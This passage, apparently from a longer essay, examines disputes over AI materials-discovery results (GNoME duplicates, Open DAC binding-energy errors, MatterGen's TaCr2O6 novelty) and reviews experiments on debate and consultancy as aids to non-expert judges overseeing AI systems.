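Chemical & Engineering News published the results for GNoME in December 2025. Chawla (2025), in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, reported 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, along with 43 sets of three and one set of four. The sets are already included in the 1,224. In Widdowson and Kurlin's *Ultra-fast detection of (near-)duplicate structures across major crystal databases*, the breakdown is 1,089 separate pairs, 43 sets of three, each of which contains three pairs, and one set of four, which contains six:

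1,089 + 43 × 3 + 6 = 1,224

Keeping one entry from each set would remove 1,178 entries, about 0.3% of the list.

The method ignores which elements the atoms are, so a duplicate pair may be one compound listed twice or two compounds with different elements in identical positions. The second would be a different kind of error, because atoms of different sizes should settle at slightly different distances. Widdowson told Chawla that replacing atoms and then running the usual simulation should produce near-duplicates, and that exact duplicates "are difficult to justify".

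DeepMind published its files, and the search takes minutes on a modest desktop computer. Anyone who doubts the count can run the search or ask a programmer to do it, even one who knows no chemistry. This makes it the easiest technical argument about GNoME for an outsider to confirm.

The files do change, however. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) audits whether two versions of DFT agree about which GNoME compounds are stable. In October 2026 it used a file with 554,054 rows, so a reader who repeats one of the older counts today should expect a different total. The audit comes with a program that recalculates 84 of its main figures from the public data. A non-expert who runs it can confirm the arithmetic, but not which version of DFT is right about a given compound.

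Kurlin and his colleagues also say that more than 10% of GNoME's stable structures may be near-duplicates of existing crystals. This figure is more damaging than the count of exact duplicates but less secure, because it depends on how similar two crystals must be to count as near-duplicates. Kurlin himself argues in *Duplicate dilemma* (2026) that every such threshold is arbitrary, because if tiny differences never matter, a long enough chain of them can turn any crystal into any other. He compares this to the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one at a time.

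By December 2025, according to Chawla, DeepMind's paper had about 1,000 citations and faced calls for retraction because of the duplicates. The exact duplicates alone are a weak case for retraction, because a correction could delete them and leave the headline figures almost unchanged. They are better evidence of carelessness, since a check that takes minutes would have caught them before publication. A case for retraction would have to depend on the near-duplicates or the disorder, which a judge needs much more expert help to assess.

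Chawla's article also said that duplicates were "flooding" databases of measured crystals. The curators of one, the Cambridge Structural Database, objected in *Duplicate Dilemma* (Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, 2026). The database holds more than 1.4 million measured structures of organic and metal-organic compounds, and Kurlin's method had flagged 8,343 of these, or 0.62%, as near-duplicates.

The curators reply that scientists are supposed to repeat measurements. A publication listed in their 1972 volume gives six measurements of a single compound at different temperatures and X-ray wavelengths. They accept that some cases need investigation, but they want to examine these individually rather than treat every match as a fault. In five pairs that Kurlin's group reported, different compounds had exactly the same atomic coordinates, and the curators say three structures were then updated or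 retracted.

This reply does not help DeepMind. Johnson and colleagues say that repeats are expected in experimental data, "unlike a computationally generated database of new crystal structures". A non-expert who hears only that both kinds of database contain duplicates would miss this difference. Outsiders can confirm the count themselves, but they still need someone to explain what it means.

### The carbon-capture candidates

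The next list was much shorter. Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2024), at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, were looking for materials that could remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. They studied metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, they used DFT to calculate how strongly thousands of these frameworks hold carbon dioxide and water, and trained machine-learning models on the results.

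A framework counted as promising if it held carbon dioxide with an energy of more than 50 kilojoules per mole and held water less strongly. The second condition matters because water vapour in the air would otherwise fill the pores. Of 5,961 frameworks without defects, 135 met both conditions.

Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that the candidates were not viable and that the excitement of the AI tool had left the authors "a little bit blinded to the reality". Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025) make the detailed case in *Correspondence on "The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery"*.

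Their main objection is about a subtraction. The binding energy is

E(framework with CO2) − E(empty framework) − E(CO2)

and a more negative result means stronger binding. To find the energy of the empty framework, the software moves the atoms until no small movement lowers the energy any further. That arrangement is not always the best one, just as a ball can come to rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. Adding a gas molecule can knock the framework out of its hollow and into a lower one.

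Suppose the true binding energy is −30 kJ/mol, but the calculation for the empty framework stopped 25 kJ/mol above its lowest-energy arrangement. When adding carbon dioxide shifts the framework into that arrangement, the calculation includes the framework's 25 kJ/mol drop in the binding energy and gives −55 kJ/mol, so a weak binder passes the test.

Jin and colleagues removed the gas molecules after each calculation, let the empty framework settle again and used the lowest energy they found. Their binding energies for carbon dioxide fell between −50 and −10 kJ/mol, the range that experiments typically give, while the original values ran from −100 to +75 kJ/mol.

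They also objected to the frameworks themselves. A program flagged about 40% of the structures as electrically charged, although the real crystals must have been neutral, usually because someone had lost hydrogen atoms from the file or removed solvent molecules incorrectly. DFT can turn such a file into a neutral structure, but not into the one chemists made.

After discarding these structures and correcting the energies, Jin and colleagues found one promising framework, which was not among the original 135. With limited computing power, they left out frameworks with unpaired electrons or with 500 or more atoms in the unit cell. Their result is a strong reason to distrust the list, but they did not search all 5,961 frameworks. They also say that their method does not guarantee the lowest possible energy.

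The original researchers, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025), answered with a new version of the dataset. In *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, they acknowledge that the old reference energies could produce artifacts. They let the empty frameworks settle again after removing the gas, as the critics had done, and say that the new energies supersede the old ones. The typical binding energy weakened by more than 10 kJ/mol. They also found and corrected a problem that the critics had not mentioned in their letter, a numerical error of more than 19 kJ/mol in about 7% of the old calculations.

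They did not concede every point. Many individual molecules of carbon dioxide or water still bind more strongly than about 48 kJ/mol after the correction, so strong binding was not always an artifact. They also kept the flagged frameworks because they are not convinced the automatic checks are reliable, but they offer a filtered dataset as an alternative.

This is reasonable for training a model, which can learn from a framework that nobody has made, but less reasonable for recommending frameworks to chemists. If the file is wrong, a chemist who follows the published recipe will get a different material from the one in the calculation.

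This exchange went better than the ones about A-Lab or GNoME. Both sides used the same data, and Jin and colleagues say they could make their criticism only because the data were public. Their DFT energies agreed well with the original ones wherever they compared the same structures. The argument therefore narrowed to which empty framework's energy to subtract, and the original authors changed their answer. Smit has since argued more broadly, with Garcia in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (2026), that data in this field are too scarce for AI to succeed without chemical insight.

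### What a non-expert has to trust

The arguments differ greatly in how much an outsider has to take on faith. The table starts with those that need the least.

| Argument | What a non-expert has to trust | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Untested compounds are not "materials" | Nothing technical | DeepMind chose the wrong word |
| H2O11 is on the list | School chemistry | At least one entry is nonsense |
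| 18,138 compounds contain scarce radioactive elements | A count that anyone can repeat, and a reference book | About 5% of the list is probably useless |
| 1,224 pairs are exact duplicates | Software that anyone can run | About 0.3% of the list is surplus |
| The carbon-capture energies used the wrong reference | The logic of a subtraction, and DFT specialists for the size of the error | The original 135 candidates need recalculating |
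| Other laboratories made over 700 of the compounds | DeepMind's matching of its list to published crystals | GNoME can predict real compounds |
| Ten random entries all have known structures | Two chemists' judgement of what counts as the same structure | New structure types probably make up at most a quarter of the list |
| 80–84% of the compounds would be disordered | A second machine-learning model | Most of the predicted structures will not form |

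The arguments about GNoME that are easiest for an outsider to check affect the fewest entries on the list. Anyone can confirm the duplicates, but removing them hardly changes the total. Margraf's estimate would change how people read most of the entries, but almost nobody outside the field can evaluate it.

Concessions partly make up for this. A reader who cannot assess Margraf's model can still see that Cubuk, who had a strong reason to defend the predictions, agrees that many of them will prove disordered. That supports the direction of the estimate, but not the figure of 80%. The revised carbon-capture dataset supports Smit's objection more strongly, because the authors accepted the specific error and recalculated the energies.

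## MatterGen: a critique that reached the referees, and an error that still passed

Critics of A-Lab and GNoME wrote after publication. While Nature was still reviewing MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of crystal structures, a referee raised against it the critics' main objection to A-Lab. Nature later published all four anonymous referees' reports and the authors' replies in a *Peer Review File*, so outsiders can see how judges with different skills handled the same claims over three rounds.

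Nature published the MatterGen paper in 2025. A year later, a chemist argued that the one compound the authors had made, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr2O6, belonged to a series of oxides known since 1971.

### What each referee checked

Three referees read the first version, which contained only calculations. A fourth joined in the second round, after the authors had added their synthesised compound. In their replies, the authors labelled each referee by field.

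| Referee | Field | Main concerns | What settled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnets without rare earths | Whether MatterGen could find known compounds, and how the authors told similar ones apart | Tests on known compounds and a clearer account of the model's limits |
| 2 | Diffusion models, the type of neural network MatterGen uses | Comparison with earlier models, equations, training details | Corrections, new comparisons and a promise to release the code |
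| 3 | AI for materials discovery | Definitions of "stable" and "novel", missing comparisons, no experiment | New novelty metrics, new comparisons and a fuller discussion of stability |
| 4 | Synthesis and characterisation | Whether the electric charges in TaCr2O6 balance, and missing experimental details | No explicit verdict |

Referee 2 wrote, "I do not have any concerns with respect to data and methodology." The referee had worked through the mathematical appendix carefully enough to find a missing minus sign, and had judged the statistics by the usual standards of machine learning. But those standards do not cover whether a structure missing from a database is new to chemists. In the second round, Referee 2 also welcomed the "experimental synthesis of some materials", although the authors had tried to make four and succeeded with only one.

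Referee 1 noticed that all the crystal files listed the lowest possible symmetry, and the authors corrected this. Referee 1 also asked how they distinguished compounds that are distinct but closely related, such as "compounds with differences in site occupancy". Two such compounds have the same arrangement of positions but different proportions of the elements that share them. The referee's phrase turned out to describe the problem with TaCr2O6 well.

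Referee 3 was the hardest to convince. The MatterGen paper counted a structure as stable if its energy was less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the convex hull. Referee 3 pointed out that lowering this limit to zero cut the number of stable structures by a factor of 25, measured against the paper's own reference data. The authors replied that chemists can often make compounds slightly above the hull, and that TaCr2O6 was 0.024 electronvolts above it.

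Referee 3 cited the A-Lab critique by Leeman and colleagues when discussing novelty. The manuscript called a structure novel if it was missing from a reference set of computed crystals, and Referee 3 wrote that this was "certainly not enough". The manuscript also reported no experiments. The referee asked for a major revision and doubted that even a revised paper would be "outstanding and game-changing enough" for Nature.

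### What the authors changed

Zeni and colleagues accepted the objection about novelty. In their reply, they correctly restated it as the need to check whether a predicted structure was only an ordered version of a known disordered compound. For their stricter test, they added the ICSD's disordered crystals to the reference set and wrote new matching software.

The new software builds on a standard program called StructureMatcher. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues, 2025) explains that this program compares two crystals by reducing each to its smallest repeating cell, lining up the axes of the two cells and checking whether the atoms are in nearly the same places. The program cannot recognise two crystals as the same if similar elements, such as gold and silver, have swapped some of their positions.

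If StructureMatcher finds no match between two ordered crystals, the new software looks for elements that could replace each other. Elements a and b qualify if

|χₐ − χ_b| ≤ 1 and 2|rₐ − r_b| / (rₐ + r_b) < 0.3

where χ is electronegativity, a measure of how strongly an atom attracts electrons, and r is the atom's radius. Zeni and colleagues chose these limits because 95% of the pairs of elements that share positions in the ICSD's disordered crystals fall within them. Tantalum and chromium qualify easily. Their electronegativities are about 1.5 and 1.7, and their radii differ by less than 4%. The software then mixes the interchangeable elements in one of the crystals and checks whether the other crystal fits the mixed version.

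The paper tests the software on 24,256 ordered versions generated from 1,196 disordered alloys. The software matched every ordered version to the alloy it came from and to no other. The paper notes that avoiding wrong matches was easy, because few of the alloys shared a formula.

The change lowered the share of novel structures among a million generated from 68% to 61%. It had a much larger effect on a search for strong magnets, where the number of stable, distinct and novel candidates fell from 248 to 59. Without Referee 3's objection, the paper might have reported about four times as many new magnet candidates.

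The revised paper also added comparisons with DiffCSP, a newer competing model. When DiffCSP was trained on MatterGen's own dataset, 33% of its structures were stable, distinct and novel, against 39% for MatterGen. Removing MatterGen's design features one at a time showed that all six tested features improved its performance. In response to Referee 1, the paper showed that MatterGen could generate thousands of known crystals that it had not seen in training, which suggests that it proposes compounds that can exist.

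The authors had TaCr2O6 made to answer the complaint about experiments. They had asked MatterGen for materials with one of four values of bulk modulus, a measure of how hard it is to compress a material from all sides. Automatic filters, one of which removed structures that matched the reference set, selected 75 of 32,768 structures. Experts then chose four, preferring compounds with few elements and easily available ingredients. Only TaCr2O6 formed. Its target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa). The authors told the referees that they had measured 158 GPa, but gave 169 GPa in the published paper.

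In their reply to Referee 3, the authors called the synthesised material "novel" and said in the same sentence that tantalum and chromium shared positions in it. The predicted compound was ordered, but the synthesised one was disordered, which Leeman and colleagues said had probably also happened with many of A-Lab's products. The next question was whether chemists already knew of a disordered oxide of tantalum and chromium with this structure.

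In their second report, Referee 3 thanked the authors, listed the "additional novelty metrics" among the improvements and supported publication, but did not mention TaCr2O6. Referees 1 and 2 were also satisfied.

### Referee 4's questions

Referee 4 began with the charges in TaCr2O6. Each oxygen ion has a charge of 2−, so the metals must balance a total of 12−. Chromium is usually 3+, so two chromium ions contribute 6+. Tantalum would then have to be 6+, but a tantalum atom has only five outer electrons to lose.

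The authors answered with X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures how tightly atoms hold their electrons and so indicates their charges. They found tantalum as 5+ and chromium as both 3+ and 4+. If half of the chromium ions are 3+ and half are 4+, the positive charges add up to 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, and the formula balances. Referee 4 accepted that this explained the composition but added that chromium 4+ is "not very commonly observed". The authors replied that it occurs in chromium dioxide (CrO2), a well-known compound with the same basic structure as their sample, called rutile.

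This was a reasonable answer, but the charges would also balance if the sample had contained more tantalum. In a rutile with the formula TaₓCr₁₋ₓO2, where tantalum is 5+, the average charge on chromium is

(4 − 5x) / (1 − x)

For TaCr2O6, x is 1/3 and the average chromium charge is 3.5. For TaCrO4, which has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, x is 1/2 and the average is exactly 3, so the compound needs no chromium in the unusual 4+ state. Every composition between these two contains both chromium 3+ and chromium 4+. Finding both charges therefore did not show that the sample was TaCr2O6, and the reply to the referee gave no measured ratio of the two. Taking the referee's objection one step further would have led to TaCrO4, which chemists had described half a century earlier.

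Referee 4 did find an earlier report of another of the four targets, Cr2MoO6, which other chemists had made at high pressure in 1978. It was therefore no surprise that Zeni and colleagues had failed to make it at ordinary pressure. They added a citation and explained that their software had classified the compound as novel because the ICSD does not list it.

By the second round, Referee 4 and the authors knew that the novelty check had missed a published compound, Cr2MoO6, among the four finalists. Cr2MoO6 was also closely related to the successful finalist, since it and the predicted TaCr2O6 both have an ordered form of the rutile structure with a unit cell three times as long as usual. But nobody asked whether TaCr2O6 had a precedent too.

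Much of the remaining discussion was about procedure. Referee 4 asked how the authors had ground their powders, and they gave the bead size and mill speed. In the last round the referee asked why they had not tried other compositions after three syntheses failed. They answered that they had wanted only one compound as a "proof of concept", and added that phrase to the abstract, the introduction and the experimental section. The *Peer Review File* ends with this reply.

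### What Juelsholt found

Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, presented the case against TaCr2O6 in the University of Liverpool's *MIF Series* seminars in November 2025 and published it in Materials Horizons the following April. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) points out that Massard and colleagues reported TaCrO4, a disordered rutile, in 1971, and that Astrov and colleagues worked out its structure a year later.

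The structure that Zeni and colleagues published for their sample is almost the same. The two unit cells have the same width to within 0.04%, and their lengths differ by 0.6%. The two groups oriented the axes differently, so drawings of the crystals look different, but after a 90° rotation all the atoms are in the same places to within measurement uncertainty.

Juelsholt then refined the diffraction pattern again, using the measurements for TaCr2O6 that Microsoft had put online. A-Lab's critics had to trace their patterns from published plots. Juelsholt started from the known compound and let the proportions of tantalum and chromium vary. The best fit was Ta0.43Cr0.57O2, with the impurity chromium oxide (Cr2O3) making up 10% of the sample by weight. Zeni and colleagues had reported one third tantalum, two thirds chromium and only 2% impurity. The new fit was also better, with a χ² of 1.5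 against 3.6 for the original. χ² compares the misfit with the measurement noise and is ideally close to 1.

Juelsholt traces the difference to a setting in the original refinement. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens a diffraction peak at angle θ by a factor of

exp(−2B sin²θ / λ²)

where λ is the wavelength and B is larger when the atoms vibrate more. Zeni and colleagues had set the vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible. The software then had to explain the weaker peaks in some other way. One way is to change the proportions of the metals, because tantalum, with 73 electrons, scatters X-rays much more strongly than chromium, with 24.

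The new composition is uncertain too. Juelsholt could get realistic vibrations only by including a correction for the diffractometer's optics, and Zeni and colleagues had not described the instrument well enough to show whether the correction was justified. But fixing the vibrations at a value ten times smaller still gave 41% tantalum, although the fit was much worse. Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again.

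The recipe is a rough check on both analyses, since the starting powders contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. If no metal escaped from the furnace and the Cr2O3 impurity makes up 10% of the product, about 40% of the metal atoms in the main compound must be tantalum, close to Juelsholt's 43%. If the impurity makes up 2%, the tantalum share is 34%, close to the original claim. Each analysis is roughly consistent with the recipe, and a better measurement of the impurity could help decide between them.

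If Juelsholt is right, the synthesized sample did not have the composition that MatterGen predicted, and the measured 169 GPa belongs to a different one. The sample would be slightly closer to the known TaCrO4, in which tantalum makes up 50% of the metal atoms, than to the target, in which it makes up 33%.

Juelsholt's subtitle, *MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset*, goes further than the evidence. The training data included close relatives of TaCr2O6, at least three ordered versions of TaCrO4 with the rutile framework. The disordered compound from 1972 was in the larger reference set that the MatterGen team used to check novelty. Juelsholt does not report TaCr2O6 itself in either set and concedes that nobody had described that exact composition before.

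### Why the novelty check missed it

The known compound was therefore in the data used for the check. Juelsholt suggests that MatterGen can treat two choices of unit cell for the same crystal as two different crystals.

Martirossyan and colleagues partly support this. They point out that the part of MatterGen that converts a crystal into numbers for the neural network is sensitive to the choice of cell. But that network generates structures, and separate matching software checks whether they are novel. The matching software reduces both crystals to their smallest cells and aligns them before the comparison, so a 90° rotation should not affect the result. It also allowed cell lengths to differ by up to 20%, and these differed by 0.6%.

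A rule about formulas is a more likely cause. The software compares a generated structure with an ordered crystal only if their formulas match, and with a disordered crystal only if the proportions of each element agree to within 10%. Scaled up to six oxygen atoms, TaCrO4 becomes Ta1.5Cr1.5O6, which has 50% more tantalum and 25% less chromium than TaCr2O6. Under this rule, the software would never have compared the two.

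Zeni and colleagues wrote that it was an open question whether crystals with different proportions of interchangeable elements are different materials, and said they would treat them as different. Their test of the software could not show the drawbacks of this choice, because they had derived each ordered crystal in the test from the disordered crystal it was supposed to match.

So the software probably worked as intended, and TaCr2O6 was novel by the authors' definition. Referee 1's question covered this case, because the disordered forms of TaCr2O6 and TaCrO4 differ mainly in site occupancy. The authors answered by explaining how they handled different arrangements of the same atoms, but did not say what happened when the proportions changed.

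If a looser rule counted every composition in a known series as known, the check would also reject compositions with valuable properties that nobody had noticed. Juelsholt would therefore count a new composition in a series as an important discovery if nobody had considered that mixture of elements or that range of compositions before, or if the exact composition gives the material better properties.

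TaCr2O6 does not meet the first condition. On the second, Juelsholt notes that TaCrO4 has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the new sample's 169 GPa, and concludes that MatterGen missed the harder material. This argument is weaker than the rest, because the MatterGen team had asked for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa, not for the hardest oxide, and a material that resists compression is not necessarily hard. The team had told Referee 1 that a superhard material also needs a high shear modulus, which measures resistance to changes of shape. Still, the known compound was closer to the team's target than the new one, so the new composition has no obvious advantage.

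### Microsoft's position and the case for human inspection

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing the critique. In June 2026, two months after the critique appeared, Microsoft still described TaCr2O6 on its website as "a novel material". The paper's definition of novelty supports that description, as does Juelsholt's concession that the exact composition was unreported, but neither addresses the objection that the sample had a different composition.

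Juelsholt concludes that people must carefully inspect every compound that MatterGen proposes. That inspection would be a form of screening, which would remove much of the system's appeal. Microsoft's announcement, *MatterGen*, presented it as a way to generate new materials directly instead of screening millions of candidates.

There is little evidence that inspection is always necessary. Apart from TaCr2O6, Juelsholt found only one group of known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions. These were iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already described as probable versions of disordered rock salts. The predicted cell of one of them, Mn5Fe3O8, is 8.84 ångströms long. If it were 9.00, exactly twice its width, its diffraction pattern would be the same as that of an ordinary disordered rock salt. However, two of the four compounds that Zeni and colleagues chose for synthesis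 had precedents that the software did not flag. Four is a very small sample, but these were the candidates that had passed every filter and an expert's review.

Inspection is also quick at that stage. A chemist could search the literature for four structures in a day or so, but nobody could do it for 32,768. The 1972 structure of TaCrO4 is also in the free Crystallography Open Database, so finding it did not require an ICSD licence.

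### Whether anyone asked the question about TaCr2O6

Referee 3 raised a usable question from the A-Lab dispute, and MatterGen adopted a better definition of novelty in response. The error still passed because no referee then asked the same question about TaCr2O6, the paper's only synthesised compound. Part of the explanation is that the manuscript did not yet contain a synthesis when Referee 3 cited the critique. TaCr2O6 was added in the same revision as the new definition, to answer a separate complaint about the lack of experiments, and it apparently satisfied that complaint without raising the earlier one again.

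The MatterGen team's own software had compared TaCr2O6 with its reference data and had not flagged it. The team also checked whether eight other structures could explain the diffraction pattern, much as Leeman and colleagues had recommended. Two of the eight were versions of TaCrO4, one ordered and one disordered, but neither had the rutile structure. The team had taken the alternatives from structures on or near the computed convex hull, which can contain only ordered crystals, so they tested the right formula with the wrong structure. They reported that none of the eight fitted even partially.

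The referees also had the necessary knowledge. Referee 4 recalled a 1978 high-pressure synthesis and saw that the charges in TaCr2O6 were odd. Referee 3 knew why a disordered product should arouse suspicion. Both had the revised manuscript in the second round, but Referee 4 used the literature to explain a failed synthesis, not to test the successful one. Referee 3 was no longer involved by the third round. None of the four referees mentioned the impossible vibrations, which Juelsholt says peer review should have caught. It isn't clear whether they had the refinement file that contained the setting.

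In a debate, an opponent would have had a reason to move from the definition of novelty to the example, TaCr2O6. Referee 3 had no such reason and could stop once the authors had made a serious effort to respond. The referees therefore heard two sides on how to define novelty, but only the authors' side on whether TaCr2O6 was novel, as a judge does in consultancy.

The more specific question would also have been easier to judge. A referee can't decide whether a definition of novelty is good enough without knowing how disorder affects crystals and where matching software fails. But to find out whether anyone had already made a rutile from tantalum, chromium and oxygen, a referee only had to search a database for those three elements.

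## What controlled experiments show about non-experts judging expert arguments

Controlled experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters already know. The experimenters show arguments to people, or to weaker AI systems, and count how often these judges choose correctly. Nobody can count how often outsiders sided with the right expert in the disputes over new materials, because the two sides never agreed on the correct answers.

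Opposing arguments have helped human judges in some experiments and made no difference in others. The results depend heavily on whether judges could check anything themselves and on what the experimenters compared debate with.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

In the first sandwiching trial, Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often made mistakes, with no opponent to argue against it. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which were too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With the chatbot's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results include only four participants per task, who each answered 100 questions.

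*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed these data. Participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if their conversation with the chatbot had gone beyond one turn. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest, though people may also talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The suspected strategy takes no skill at spotting errors, and it stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question its user can. A referee who checks the robotics in a paper and takes the crystallography on trust is using much the same strategy.

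Early debate experiments used the same kind of stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about the stories. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in the consultancies with human experts happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Like the judges, readers could not see A-Lab's original measurements, but A-Lab's critics could not see them either, whereas the debaters could read the story.

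In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and hid the story from the judges. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more capable, because they agreed with those consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right. Kenton and colleagues then tested weak AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently more accurate than the judge's own direct answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

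Other researchers gave people a critique instead of a debate. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues reported a similar benefit for computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models are better critics, but also write answers that are harder to criticise. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that McAleese's critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

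Like the participants in these critique experiments, readers of the published critique of A-Lab had a list of alleged faults and had to decide which were real.

### Debates about contested and unfamiliar claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

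Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then read three rounds of argument, either from two AI debaters or from one AI consultant, and could ask questions along the way. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time. The AI systems had the relevant sources and cited them, but the judges could not look at the sources themselves. People who followed the GNoME dispute through news reports were in a similar position.

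In 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Even with no opponent, the consultant was more persuasive when it was right, but it still often misled judges. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

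Rahman and colleagues also measured how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the judge's stated probability of being right, and o is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. After hearing a single expert, they would have done better to say every time that they had no idea.

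Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, which brings their experiment closer to the materials disputes. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. In each debate, one copy of an AI system defended a true statement and another copy defended a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no source text. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

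Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a different fact from the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Confident judges were right more often. Judges were right 61.3% of the time across the ordinary debates and those that a group went on to discuss, while those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted votes and gave confident judges' votes more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards.

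Discussing the debate in groups did not improve the judges' individual accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterward. This gives some support to journals' practice of collecting separate referee reports, as Nature did for MatterGen, although those referees differed in skill much more than these judges did.

### A gain over consultancy is not always a gain over judging alone

Most of these experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such a consultant would be right half the time, however much the judge knew beforehand. Suppose a judge is right with probability a when working alone, and gives in to the consultant in a fraction f of cases, regardless of who is right. The judge's accuracy then becomes

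f/2 + (1 − f)a

A judge who is 63% accurate alone and gives in 30% of the time falls to 59% accuracy. Debate can beat 59% just by leaving the judge's original opinion unchanged.

The table compares debate with consultancy and with the judges' own first answers, in percentage points.

| Judges | Final accuracy compared with consultancy | Final accuracy compared with their own first answers |
|---|---|---|
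| Rahman and colleagues, all | +10.1 | +6.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, judges who accepted the consensus | +15.2 | +6.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, judges who doubted it | +4.7 | +7.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, all | +8.9 | +16.3 |

Among Rahman's doubters, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant and was less than a third of its advantage among the other judges. Both groups gained the same amount from debate, so this difference does not show that debate works badly on sceptics. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 points among judges who accepted the consensus and raised it by 5.0 points among the doubters.

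Carro's debate group has the opposite problem, a large gain from a low start. Only 41.3% of its judges were right at the start, which is worse than guessing. Tossing a coin would have raised that to about 50%, more than half of their gain. The percentages imply that 53 of the 92 judges ended up right, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The judges held fewer false beliefs after the debates, but the result does not show that they were good at judging the arguments. The 8.9-point lead over consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

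A judge's first answer is a poor measure of how well they would judge alone. Rahman's judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim but gave their first answer before reading anything. A fairer comparison would give people the same amount of time to research the question by themselves.

The usual consultant, who is told which answer to defend, is also a poor model of a scientist. Nobody told the A-Lab researchers which side to take, so they are more like a consultant in open consultancy, who defends the answer they believe. If such a consultant is usually right, a judge can do well by simply agreeing, which makes open consultancy harder for debate to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which another method had beaten open consultancy.

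### When judges already know the expert's answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of this harder kind, in which they told participants that the AI system was usually but not always right. Referees and readers are in this situation too, since they know a paper's conclusions before they judge it.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the system for as long as they liked and answered again. Before the questioning, half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers.

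People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the system. If they had always agreed with the system, they would have been right 75% of the time. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but debate-style arguments had no significant benefit in the main analysis.

The arguments did help when the system was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the system's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had noticed the system contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it said. In another 20, the system had switched to supporting the right answer.

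In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web searching per question. All of them first saw an AI system's answer and reasoning, and half also received its suggestions about what to look up. Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

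Ten more people did the same research without seeing anything from the AI system, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the average could be several points off, but these results give no sign that seeing the system's answer made people better judges.

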